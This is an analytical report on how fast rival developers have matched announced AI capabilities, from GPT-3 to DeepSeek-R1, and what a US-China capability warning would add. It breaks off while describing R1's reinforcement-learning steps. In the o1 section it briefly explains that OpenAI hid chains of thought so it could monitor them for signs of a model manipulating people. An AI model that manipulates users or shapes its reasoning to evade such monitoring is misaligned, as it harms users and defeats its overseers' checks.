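# How quickly rivals match announced AI capabilities, and what a government warning would add

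## What an announcement tells rivals, and how matching is measured

When a frontier developer (a company whose best AI models are among the most capable in the world at the time) announces a new capability, other developers often reach comparable results within months. This pattern bears on how much a rival state would learn if a government warned it that an AI system had crossed a dangerous capability threshold, and how much sooner the rival would then have such a system of its own.

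The United States and China have recently come close to this situation. In September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Within a week both governments announced a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents in nearly identical statements (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, ChinaTechNews, 2026). In November Bessent added that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China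 AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026).

An incident alert is a report that something has gone wrong. A government issues a capability warning to tell another government that an AI system has crossed a specified dangerous capability threshold. The two governments' announcements of the channel mention only incidents. In practice the two kinds of message overlap, because a government that reports that an AI agent broke into a power company also reveals that AI agents can do so.

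### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or more adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers in two main stages. In pretraining, the network predicts each next fragment of a very large body of text and other data, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the right fragment more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned in this way to work through a long chain of thought before answering. Both stages use compute, the arithmetic that specialised chips perform. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies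 of OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 and eight similar models, estimates that the compute for GPT-3 cost about $49 million including trial and error, with a 90 percent range of $15 million to $130 million. The study found that limited access to compute held other developers back most, followed by the difficulty of finding experienced engineers, and an announcement gives rivals neither compute nor engineers.

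### Five layers of disclosure

An announcement is the first public statement by a developer that its system has a capability, with or without access to the system. It may give away very little or nearly everything. What a rival can learn falls into five layers, from least to most:

1. That the capability exists. The rival gains knowledge of feasibility: it knows that someone has achieved the result with the chips and money available today, but not how.
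2. The general direction of the method. A phrase such as "reinforcement learning on long chains of thought" or "the same design with ten times the compute" rules out many alternatives, and a research manager then knows which experiments to pay for first.
3. The system's outputs, through public access. A rival that can query the system can run its own tests, find out where the system fails and set a target for its own model. It can also collect the answers and train on them.
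4. The published method. A paper that gives the architecture, the data and the training settings spares the rival much of the search. The rival still has to buy or rent the chips and get a large training run to work.
5. The weights. Anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the system at once, and can train it further. Rethink Priorities estimated that a day of running BLOOM, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) of about GPT-3's size, would cost some $240 in compute and produce 150 million English words.

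The ranking reflects how much work each layer saves, but developers can disclose the layers in a different order. For example, OpenAI published a detailed paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 but did not release the weights. A spy could also steal the weights of an unannounced model.

A capability warning would normally carry the first layer and perhaps a little of the second. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which discusses how China might prepare for AI emergencies, suggests that developers announce in advance how they will test for dangerous capabilities and where the thresholds lie. A warning that referred to such a threshold would name a kind of harm and a level of skill, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. The subject alone hints at what tasks the developer trained the model on. Officials who received the warning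 would also ask questions, and the answers could reveal more about the method. But the sender would not need to hand over outputs, a training recipe or weights.

A bare warning is hard to act on, which creates some pressure to say more. *Coordinated Disclosure* (2024) proposes a reporting system for dual-use AI capabilities (those with both beneficial and harmful uses), so that governments, AI companies and other defenders have time to reduce the risks. Working groups would pick out capabilities that could help defenders and share them. Extra detail mostly helps within one country and among organisations that want the same defences. But a rival state is both a defender and a competitor, so a detail that helps it patch its software may also help it build the AI system.

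### Matching, replication and distillation

A follower is a developer that reaches a capability after another developer has announced it. Matching means reaching comparable measured performance by any route. Replication is narrower and means deliberately trying to reproduce a particular system or its method.

The models that came after GPT-3 show the difference between matching and replication. DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, matched GPT-3 without replicating it by training a better model, Gopher, that was not intended as a copy. Meta built OPT-175B as an explicit replica, and it performed about as well as the original. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to replicate GPT-3 but had not succeeded by the time Rethink Priorities wrote its study in 2022. Under that study's definition, a replication must have the same architecture as the original, start from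 random weights and score within two percentage points of the original on the same benchmarks, or standard tests.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The follower sends the stronger model many prompts, stores the responses and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The follower's model gains some of the skill even if the follower never learns how the first developer produced it. Distillation needs the third layer, access to outputs. If outsiders cannot query a system, a warning about it does not enable them to distil it.

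### Measuring the lag

The lag is the time from an announcement or release to the first comparable result from a follower. Its length depends on which dates are used, because a developer finishes a model, announces it and releases it on different days, sometimes many months apart. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and that DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, in both cases partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. The table shows the lag for the same events under several choices of date.

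| Counting from | Counting to | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper could have been ready (about January 2020) | DeepMind finishes Gopher (December 2020) | 11 months |
| OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper (May 2020) | DeepMind finishes Gopher (December 2020) | 7 months |
| OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper (May 2020) | DeepMind publishes the Gopher paper (December 2021) | 19 months |
| OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper (May 2020) | Meta publishes OPT-175B (May 2022) | 23 months |

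Counting from general release gives a negative lag. OpenAI didn't drop the waiting list for GPT-3 until November 2021, when DeepMind had already had its better model for eleven months.

These figures are all correct, but they suit different purposes. A customer choosing between products cares about release dates. Measuring the leader's technical lead requires comparing the dates when developers finished their models, which outsiders seldom learn. For capability warnings, the period that matters is between the day a developer finishes a model and the day it announces the capability, because after the announcement the first layer is public and a warning mostly repeats it.

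The lag also depends on the standard for "comparable". In the table, it rises from 7 months to 23 when the count ends at a rival's first successful copy of the model instead of a rival's first better model. Judgements of a single model vary too. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI had previewed o1, *On DeepSeek’s r1* placed it "a notch below o1", and *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* called its reasoning "somewhat comparable" while rejecting the conclusion that China had caught up. Benchmark scores tend to give earlier dates, since a follower can train for well-known tests and match the leader on them before matching it in ordinary work. The first follower may also be a company in the leader's own country or an allied one, whereas a government considering a warning needs the date for developers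 in the state it would warn.

### Why a lag is not a speed-up

The speed-up is how much earlier a follower matches a capability because someone told it of the capability. Two subtractions make the difference plain:

lag = (date the follower matched) − (date of the announcement)

speed-up = (date the follower would have matched without the news) − (date it matched with the news)

The lag runs from the announcement to the rival's match, and both dates can be looked up. The speed-up depends on when the rival would have matched the capability without the announcement, which has to be estimated. Suppose a developer announces a capability in January and a rival matches it in June, a lag of five months. If the rival had been training a similar model since the previous autumn and would have finished in June anyway, the speed-up is zero. If the news led it to move chips from another project and it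 would otherwise have finished in September, the speed-up is three months, although the lag is still five.

A shorter lag can even go with a weaker causal link to the announcement. Preparing and training a large model takes months, so a rival that matches a capability within a few weeks had probably started before it heard anything, unless it took a shortcut such as distillation. OPT-175B has the longest lag in the table but the clearest causal link, since Meta could hardly have set out to replicate GPT-3 without knowing about it.

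Rethink Priorities estimated how soon another developer would have caught up if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor the earlier paper on scaling laws, the regularities that let developers predict how performance improves with more compute and data. It estimated that another developer would have arrived at either a model with GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws after about six months, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 18 months. This is one researcher's judgement, and the range is wide. The estimate also covers the effect of everything in the two papers, including the method. Knowing only that such a model was feasible, which is most of what a warning would convey, should have sped rivals up by less.

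### The four-minute mile

The usual argument that simply knowing a feat is possible helps others match it relies on an example from athletics. Nobody had run a mile in under four minutes until Roger Bannister did it in May 1954, and several others followed soon after. On this view, runners had been held back partly by doubt that it could be done, and they tried harder once Bannister had shown that it could.

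A rival's announcement would affect AI developers through their investment decisions. A company will start a project only if the probability of success multiplied by the value of success is greater than the cost. If a project costs $100 million and would be worth $500 million, a company that puts its chances at 10 percent will stay out, while one that puts them at 50 percent will already be working on it. A rival's success raises both companies' estimates but changes only the first company's plans. Learning that a capability is feasible should therefore matter most to developers that have the means to build it but doubt that it can be built.

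GPT-3 fits this description fairly well. According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind and Google's own AI laboratories already had the engineers, data and computing power for such a model, but lacked insight into how useful it would be and how predictably larger models improve. The study ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities first among the factors that sped up the development of similar models, ahead of sponsored compute and open-source tools.

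Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who became a White House adviser on AI in 2025, has used the four-minute mile to explain why the capabilities of frontier models stay so close together, citing the run of reasoning models that followed o1. When he spells out what the metaphor means for AI, he lists intense competition, a similar pool of ideas and research directions, and roughly similar access to capital and compute. None of these is a change in what developers believe is possible. Developers that read the same papers, buy the same chips and compete for the same customers would reach similar results at similar times even if none of them announced anything.

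The four-minute mile leaves the same doubt. Forty-six days after Bannister's run, John Landy of Australia also broke four minutes and took Bannister's record. Landy had run 4:02 in December 1952 and had been trying to break four minutes ever since. Bannister's run may have spurred him on, but 46 days is too short for a runner to reach that speed unless he is already close. With AI models, too, the best evidence is what the follower was doing before the announcement, which is usually harder to find out than the date it caught up.

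## GPT-3, AlphaFold 2, GPT-4 and Sora, 2020 to 2024

Between 2020 and 2024, developers announced four AI systems that were well ahead of anything else publicly known: GPT-3, the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 2, the language model GPT-4 and the video generator Sora. Rivals knew from the first day that each result was feasible, yet they took from under four months to nearly two years to match or approach it. GPT-3 is the best documented case, because Ben Cottier tried to estimate the speed-up as well as the lag in his Rethink Priorities study.

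### Cottier's nine case studies

Cottier spent about 500 hours on the research, mostly between April and August 2022, and consulted some 30 experts, about 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it was trained to predict the next piece of text, used all its parameters for every prediction, and took at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. Seven of the nine models qualified. The other two, PanGu-alpha from China and EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, were clearly weaker and are useful mainly for showing what limited developers with less money.

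Hardly anyone tried to copy GPT-3. Cottier found nine GPT-3-like models that came before Meta's replica, OPT-175B, and in each the developer had changed something. DeepMind's Gopher and Google's PaLM were much larger than GPT-3, Jurassic-1-Jumbo from the Israeli company AI21 Labs had a bigger vocabulary, and DeepMind's Chinchilla made better use of its compute. These developers could probably have replicated GPT-3, but a better model, or one for another language, was more useful and drew more attention. The date of the first replica is therefore a poor guide to when rivals reached the capability.

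### Gopher's hidden year and Meta's late start

DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours in November and December 2020, with nearly twice the compute of GPT-3, but didn't publish its paper on the model until a year later. Geoffrey Irving, the paper's last author, told Cottier that DeepMind also held back the code, data and weights to limit the spread of "objects that can cause harm if not aligned further".

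During that year the public record was misleading. The South Korean company Naver was the first to announce a GPT-3-like model after GPT-3, with HyperCLOVA in May 2021. An outsider would have concluded that nobody had matched GPT-3 until Naver did a year later, but DeepMind had already had a better model for five months. A government that judges a rival state's laboratories by what they publish could make the same mistake.

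The starting date is uncertain too. Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, seven months before publishing it. If so, OpenAI's lead over DeepMind, measured between the dates the two models finished training, would have been about 14 months, half of which passed before OpenAI announced GPT-3.

Most of Meta's 23 months passed before it started work, so they overstate the time it takes to copy a large model. Its core team of 11 people went from the start of the project to a trained model in 78 days, including 33 days of training, and Meta published four months later. The project therefore began in about October 2021, some 17 months after the GPT-3 paper. Waiting made it much cheaper. Rethink Priorities estimates that compute for the final training run cost about $1.7 million for OPT-175B and $12 million for GPT-3. Much of the difference comes from newer Nvidia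 chips, which were up to six times as efficient as the ones OpenAI had used. Meta could also draw on methods and software that others had published in the meantime.

OPT-175B may not have matched GPT-3. It scored about 2 percent lower on average across the 14 benchmarks that both developers reported, which was just within Cottier's limit for a successful replication. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B was very likely significantly worse overall. Meta also gave the weights only to researchers whose requests it approved. In November 2022 Cottier was 90 percent confident that nobody could yet freely download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3, although GLM-130B, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, came very close. So 23 months is best read as a minimum for an open model of GPT-3's full quality.

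### How Cottier estimated the speed-up

To estimate how much the news of GPT-3 sped others up, Cottier first considered what date experts would have predicted for such a model if asked just before it appeared. He made three guesses at that date and gave each a weight.

| Basis of the guess | How early GPT-3 was | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average trends in training compute | 25 months | 30% |
| The language-model trend, allowing for a model with ten times the average compute | 2 months | 50% |
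| A remark by one researcher | 12 months | 20% |

The top row averages five trend lines, which reached GPT-3's level of compute between 9 and 75 months after the real date. Cottier gave it a low weight because it describes typical systems, whereas GPT-3 was among the most expensive of its time. To correct for this, the middle row uses the date when the trend reached a tenth of GPT-3's compute, since models that used ten times the compute of the trend were common. The last row is based on a comment from a researcher at an AI safety laboratory, who told Cottier that GPT-3 "probably pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier".

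0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

Cottier's 90 percent interval runs from 5 to 17 months, though he says it should probably be wider because two of the guesses use the same data.

The result depends heavily on the weights, which are a matter of judgement. GPT-3 was two months early, and hardly a surprise, if only the middle row is used, but about 20 months early if that row is left out.

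Cottier took the 11 months as his starting estimate of the speed-up, then lowered it for two reasons. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, told him that GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not surprising. Leading developers had also been growing more interested in such models since 2018, which the trend lines did not fully capture. He settled on six months for both DeepMind and Google, with a 90 percent interval of 1 to 18 months. The interval is wide because, he says, he knew almost nothing about what either company had been planning.

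The same six months is also Cottier's estimate of how soon another developer would have caught up if OpenAI had not published its papers. The two figures are a single estimate, so neither supports the other. Cottier also uses the researcher's remark twice, in estimating the 11 months and as evidence for the speed-up.

The most informative source was Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019. He told Cottier that DeepMind staff had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived, because they wanted to use them in research on aligning AI with human intentions. He added that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". So DeepMind was already scaling up its models when GPT-3 was announced, and the announcement made the project bigger, faster or both. It is hard to tell more from the dates. DeepMind began Gopher's final training run a little over five months after the GPT-3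 paper, and Cottier thought that a developer with experience of smaller models could prepare for such a run in about two months. DeepMind therefore had time to choose Gopher's size in response to GPT-3, but it may also have planned that size earlier.

Cottier also couldn't tell which news had mattered. People at rival laboratories may have heard about GPT-3 before the paper, since information sometimes leaks between them. OpenAI released the paper in May 2020 without a blog post and deliberately wrote it to avoid hype. The publicity came in July, after early users posted demonstrations on Twitter, many showing GPT-3 writing working software. Until 11 July, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 or 2 percent of their peak later that month. Irving didn't say whether by "GPT-3" he meant any early leaks, the paper or the July publicity.

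The difference matters for a capability warning, because a warning would resemble the rumour more than the paper or the demonstrations. If the demonstrations spurred rivals, a bare statement that such a model existed might have had much less effect. But specialists at DeepMind and Google could understand the paper without Twitter, and public search interest is a weak measure of what they were thinking.

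Cottier also thought that nobody else was about to produce a similar model independently, mainly because no developer announced one for a year, which was more than enough time to build one from scratch. But DeepMind had a finished model for half of that year without telling anyone. Another developer could have done the same, although Cottier knew of none.

### Compute, engineers and shared tools

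Compute was the largest obstacle for most followers. Cottier estimated that it made up 87 percent of a typical project's combined spending on compute and salaries. As far as he could tell, the only developers of GPT-3-like models in the two years after GPT-3 were companies that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million in capital, sometimes in partnership with universities or state bodies. EleutherAI, a group below that threshold, borrowed chips for free from the cloud company CoreWeave, but not enough of them, and its best model used about a sixth of GPT-3's compute. Sid Black, one of its main contributors, put the chance that the team had the skills for a full replication at 40 to 50 percent.

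A more skilled team could succeed with less money. With only about $2 million for compute, a team would have had to get the training right almost at once, and Cottier estimated that only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the talent and hardware to do that. With $10 million, a team could afford failed runs, and about four people with a combined two years of full-time experience training large models would have been enough. The scarce people were engineers who could split one training run across hundreds or thousands of chips and find out why it kept failing. One researcher told Cottier that the work needed less creativity than most people believe.

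Published details of the method brought modest savings. EleutherAI copied the training settings in the GPT-3 paper instead of searching for its own, which Cottier guesses saved it a month. A full set of such settings would save perhaps 8 percent of the compute for a replica. The lack of open training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by about two weeks. These rough guesses suggest that details of the method help weak teams more than strong ones.

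Followers got much of their help from companies other than OpenAI. In September 2019 Nvidia published Megatron-LM, software for training large language models on many chips, and it later published a paper on doing this with thousands of chips. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and the international group that built BLOOM all used the software. Cottier calls this kind of process a "diffusion cascade", in which tools, data sets, smaller models and published details accumulate until a developer can rebuild a system that its creator never released. He judged the tools to be the most important of these. A cascade can continue whether or not anyone announces the finished system, which is one reason a follower might match the system about as soon without an announcement.

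Cottier ranked sponsored compute second, after publicity, among the factors that sped up followers, and governments helped provide it. Two French state agencies gave the BLOOM group €3 million worth of supercomputer time, and the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory took part in PanGu-alpha. A government that took a capability warning seriously could likewise give its own developers compute, the resource that followers most often lacked.

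All of this evidence comes from one kind of model. When readers pointed out that small groups had matched OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 much faster, Cottier replied that cost was probably a large part of the reason. The open image generator Stable Diffusion needed about a sixth of GPT-3's compute and ran on newer chips, which by his rough calculation made it about 36 times cheaper to train. AlphaFold 2 was cheaper still, and a university group followed within months.

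### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

AlphaFold 2 is a neural network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind revealed its results in late 2020 at CASP14, a blind contest held every two years. AlphaFold 2's median prediction scored 92.4 on a scale where 80 means, roughly, that 80 percent of the protein is right. "Never in my life had I expected to see a scientific advance so rapid", the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi wrote that December in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*. He had expected scores above 90 only towards the end of the decade.

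DeepMind gave a 30-minute talk on its method, which AlQuraishi called "almost entirely devoid of detail". After the previous contest, in 2018, DeepMind had explained the first AlphaFold well enough for many groups to reproduce the results right away. This time the audience learned the outline of the design and little else. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list what they took from the talk:

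- The network starts from the raw sequences of many related proteins, where earlier methods had started from statistics that summarised them.
- It uses attention, the mechanism that language models use to relate distant words, to relate distant parts of the protein chain.
- It passes information back and forth between the sequences and a map of the distances between amino acids.
- It then adjusts the positions of the atoms directly in three dimensions.
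- DeepMind trained all these parts together, from the sequence to the final shape.

Baek and most of the core team worked in David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, which had come second to DeepMind in the contest. In *They have shown that this is not some impossible thing*, Baek told Endpoints News that the announcement felt "like I just lost my job". DeepMind had not said when other scientists could use AlphaFold 2, so the laboratory set out to build something similar.

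With no published method to follow, the team tried many ways of connecting the parts. It first built a network with two tracks, one for sequences and one for distances, which did considerably better than the laboratory's own contest entry. It then added a third track, its own idea, so that the network could revise the three-dimensional shape throughout the calculation instead of only at the end. This version, which the team called RoseTTAFold, gave the best results of everything they tried. From 15 May 2021 it took part in a continuous blind test of public prediction services, and over the next five weeks it beat all the others. It reached other scientists in June, and the paper came out on 15 July, the same day as DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 2. The usual figure of seven months measures the time to publication, but the team had a working system after about five and a half.

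Sources differ on how closely RoseTTAFold matched AlphaFold 2. UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*, the university's own announcement, said that the team had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance, and a news story on Portside said that RoseTTAFold performed nearly as well. For *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research group Epoch AI read the scores off the published chart and found an average of 80.3 for RoseTTAFold and 90.2 for AlphaFold 2 on a common measure of how well two shapes agree, which is a large gap at this level of accuracy. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that their system was not as good and suggest that limited hardware may have been one reason. Because of limited memory, they could train only on pieces of large proteins. DeepMind also used far more compute for each prediction, running several chips for days, while RoseTTAFold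 needed about ten minutes on one.

Epoch AI cites this case as evidence for the four-minute-mile effect, and a good argument supports that reading. AlQuraishi distinguishes scientific problems, where nobody knows whether a route to a solution exists, from engineering problems, where competent experts know which pieces they need and only have to put in the work. He thinks AlphaFold 2 turned most of what remained in protein structure prediction from a scientific problem into an engineering one, because "now we do know, that a solution is possible". A group that might have spent years on other approaches could commit to this one.

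But the Washington team learned from DeepMind's talk which ideas to combine, as well as that a solution was possible. Many of those ideas were already known. AlQuraishi had built one of the first networks to predict a protein's shape directly from its sequence, and his group had spent two years on the kind of three-dimensional refinement that DeepMind used. Nobody outside DeepMind knew that these ideas would work so well together. If DeepMind had published only its scores, the team's search would surely have taken longer, though we can't tell by how much.

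The speed-up is just as hard to estimate. In 2018 AlQuraishi predicted that the field would reach median scores between 70 and 90 by the 2022 contest. RoseTTAFold's accuracy was probably in that range, although the two scores measure slightly different things, so it arrived perhaps a year or more ahead of the forecast. But DeepMind had just shown that the forecast was far too cautious, and the Baker laboratory, the strongest academic competitor in the field, would have kept improving anyway.

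### GPT-4's year in the lead

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. It led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. The longest lead since then was 98 days, by OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and the median lead for the 17 models that have led since GPT-4 is about seven weeks.

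During that year, rivals knew that GPT-4 was possible and could also query it. OpenAI did not disclose the model's architecture, size or training compute, but the general approach of training a very large language model and then training it further on human feedback was common knowledge. If doubt about what was possible had been the main thing holding rivals back, they should have matched GPT-4 quickly in 2023.

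Part of the year's delay was unavoidable, because even a company that learned on release day exactly how to build a better model would have to train it. Epoch AI points out that this might take three months, and in practice developers also spend time finding out what works. That still leaves most of the year to explain. The most likely causes are those Cottier found for GPT-3, which were the cost of compute and the shortage of people who can manage very large training runs. Anthropic, the first company to overtake GPT-4, fits this explanation, since its founders included people who had built GPT-3 at OpenAI. But nobody has studied the delay after GPT-4 as Cottier did for GPT-3, so this remains an inference from the timing.

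The 352 days run until a rival's model scored higher, by however small a margin. A rival could have come level in practice some time before, so the actual lag may have been shorter. Epoch AI does not score models from before 2023 in the public index, so it is impossible to say whether GPT-3 led for as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* suggests that GPT-4 was an outlier at its release and that competition has become much fiercer since.

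The GPT-4 case shows that a well-funded rival can know that a capability exists, use it every day, and still need most of a year to catch up. The news may still have had an effect despite the long lag. Rivals may have spent far more on compute than they had planned because of GPT-4, and without it they might have needed two years instead of one.

### Sora and Kling

On 15 February 2024 OpenAI published clips from Sora, a model that turned a written description into up to a minute of video. Only testers and a small number of artists could use it. A technical report described Sora as a diffusion transformer, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, using the same type of network as a language model. Sora worked on small blocks of video that covered both space and time. The report showed that quality improved with more training compute, but it left out the details of the model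 and how OpenAI had built it.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, presented Kling on 6 June 2024, less than four months after OpenAI announced Sora. Kuaishou advertised high-definition clips of up to two minutes and let invited users try the model through its video-editing app. OpenAI did not open Sora to paying customers until 9 December, six months after Kling appeared.

It is hard to establish whether Kling was as good as Sora in June 2024. Demonstrations of the two models looked similar in length, sharpness and movement, but OpenAI had chosen the clips it showed, and hardly anyone outside the company could give both models the same prompts. By the time Sora was generally available, both models had newer versions.

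Kuaishou could not have trained Kling on large numbers of Sora's outputs, because it could not query the model and OpenAI had published only a limited set of clips. Beyond its own resources, it had only those clips and the outline in the report, which is close to what a capability warning with a hint about the method would provide. Yet four months is very little time to assemble a data set, design and train a large video model, and put it into an app. Kuaishou runs one of the largest video platforms in China and already employed people working on AI video, and researchers had published the basic design, the diffusion transformer, in 2022. Kuaishou had probably done much of the groundwork before February, and Sora may have changed the project's size and urgency more than its direction.

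### Knowledge of feasibility against compute and skill

| System | What rivals learned at first | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Results and much of the method | Gopher | 7 months to a finished, better model |
| GPT-3 | Results and much of the method | OPT-175B | 23 months to a published replica |
| AlphaFold 2 | Results and an outline of the design | RoseTTAFold | About 7 months, with lower accuracy |
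| GPT-4 | Results and access to outputs | Claude 3 Opus | 352 days to a higher score |
| Sora | Selected clips and an outline of the design | Kling | Under 4 months, with quality uncertain |

These lags differ by a factor of about six, although every follower learned on the first day that the capability was possible. If that knowledge were what followers mainly needed, the lags should be similar. They also don't shrink as developers disclose more. Rivals could use GPT-4 as much as they liked and took almost a year to pass it, while the makers of RoseTTAFold and Kling had little more than an outline and were quicker. The comparison is rough because it treats a higher score, a near miss and a claim of equal performance all as matches, and because four famous systems are a small and unrepresentative sample.

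The cost of the task explains the pattern better. Epoch AI estimates that AlphaFold 2 took about 3 × 10²¹ operations to train and RoseTTAFold about half that. GPT-3 took around a hundred times as many as AlphaFold 2. A university laboratory could afford to train RoseTTAFold, but it could not have trained a rival to GPT-3 on its own, let alone to GPT-4. The followers that moved fast also had a team already working on the same problem. DeepMind was scaling up language models before it read about GPT-3, and the Baker laboratory was the runner-up in the contest that AlphaFold 2 won. Of these followers, only Meta seems to have started in response to the announcement, and it waited 17 months to do so.

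Knowing that a capability was feasible made a difference by changing how followers used the people and chips they already had. DeepMind gave more weight to a project already under way, and the Baker laboratory stopped improving its old design and built a new one. All the news together probably sped up followers like these by some months, and Cottier's range of 1 to 18 months is the only real estimate. The news was not enough for EleutherAI, which had read the same paper as DeepMind and knew as much about GPT-3 but could not get the chips.

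## From OpenAI's o1 to DeepSeek-R1, September 2024 to early 2025

OpenAI announced o1, the first well-known reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. Ten weeks later the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model with similar scores in mathematics, and in January 2025 two Chinese companies reported scores close to those of the full o1. Money was less of an obstacle for them than for those who followed GPT-3 and GPT-4, because they already had strong language models, and turning one into a reasoning model costs far less than training the original. Knowledge of the method therefore mattered more this time, and OpenAI disclosed very little about it.

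### What OpenAI disclosed and withheld

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1, describes the method in a few sentences. OpenAI used a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" to train the model to make better use of its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. The model learned to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one failed. The post also includes two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for the best American high-school students, which rose steadily as OpenAI multiplied the compute for reinforcement learning, and also as it multiplied the compute the model used to think about each question.

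The post gave scores for two versions, o1-preview and o1. ChatGPT users and selected developers could use o1-preview the same day. OpenAI was still working on o1, and outsiders saw only its test results.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
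| Codeforces (programming contests), percentile among human competitors | 11 | 62 | 89 |

The first three rows show results for a single answer to each question. o1 reached 93 percent on AIME when it answered each question 1,000 times and a learned scoring function ranked the answers.

OpenAI did not disclose o1's size, its base model, the problems it was trained on, how its attempts were graded or which algorithm was used. It also hid the raw chains of thought and showed users a summary written by the model. OpenAI cited safety and competitive advantage among its reasons. It wanted to search the chains for signs that a model was manipulating people, which would work only if it had not trained the model to make its chains look acceptable, and it did not want to show users such unfiltered text. Rivals could collect o1-preview's answers, but they had little of the reasoning behind them beyond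 a handful of complete chains that OpenAI included in the post as examples.

Of the five layers of disclosure, rivals got the first, a few sentences of the second and part of the third. Some of the second was already known. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison suggested thinking of the new models as an extension of "think step by step" prompting, a trick he traced to a paper of May 2022. The charts were probably more useful to rivals, because they showed that reinforcement learning on chains of thought kept improving results as OpenAI used more compute for it.

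### Lags of 69, 130 and 46 days

Academics made one of the first public attempts to work out the method. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) described what a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other institutions had tried in the first 26 days. Companies followed from November. OpenAI released the full o1 in ChatGPT on 5 December, so the table counts days from both releases. A negative number means the follower's release came before OpenAI's. All scores are the developers' own.

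| Date | System | Days after o1-preview | Days after full o1 | AIME 2024 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2024 | O1 Replication Journey | 26 | −58 | – | 47% |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 69 | −15 | 52.5% | 91.6% |
| 28 November 2024 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | 77 | −7 | 50.0% | 90.6% |
| 19 December 2024 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 98 | 14 | 73.3% (January update) | – |
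| 20 January 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 | 130 | 46 | 77.5% | 96.2% |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | 46 | 79.8% | 97.3% |

DeepSeek took 69 days to beat o1-preview in mathematics. It was still well behind in science, scoring 58.5 percent on GPQA Diamond compared with 73.3 percent for o1-preview.

DeepSeek's lag in matching the full o1 was 130 days from OpenAI's announcement to the release of R1, or 46 days from when customers got the full o1. OpenAI had published o1's score of 74.4 percent on AIME in September, so rivals knew from then on that a model could score that high. DeepSeek was already close when the full o1 came out, having released R1-Lite-Preview two weeks earlier. OpenAI announced a stronger model, o3, on 20 December, before R1 came out.

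It is harder to say whether the September announcement started these projects. A ten-week lag is weaker evidence of an earlier start here than it would be for a model like GPT-3, because reinforcement learning on an existing model is much quicker than pretraining. The main training run behind R1 took 198 hours, or just over eight days, so a team with a good model and working software could have started after 12 September and had results by 20 November. The dates alone cannot show whether DeepSeek was using the method before o1, or whether it learned from OpenAI's outputs.

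### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI, published its method. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, it started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had finished pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens (short fragments of text). DeepSeek first used this to make an experimental model called R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without any worked solutions from people to imitate. Each round of training had four steps:

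1. The software gave the model a problem with a known answer and told it to write its reasoning first and its answer second, each between set markers.
2. The model wrote 16 separate solutions.
3. A program graded them. In mathematics it compared the final answer with the correct one and gave 1 point or 0. In programming it ran the model's code on a set of test cases. Solutions also earned a reward for using the markers properly.
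4. The software used the grades to adjust the weights.

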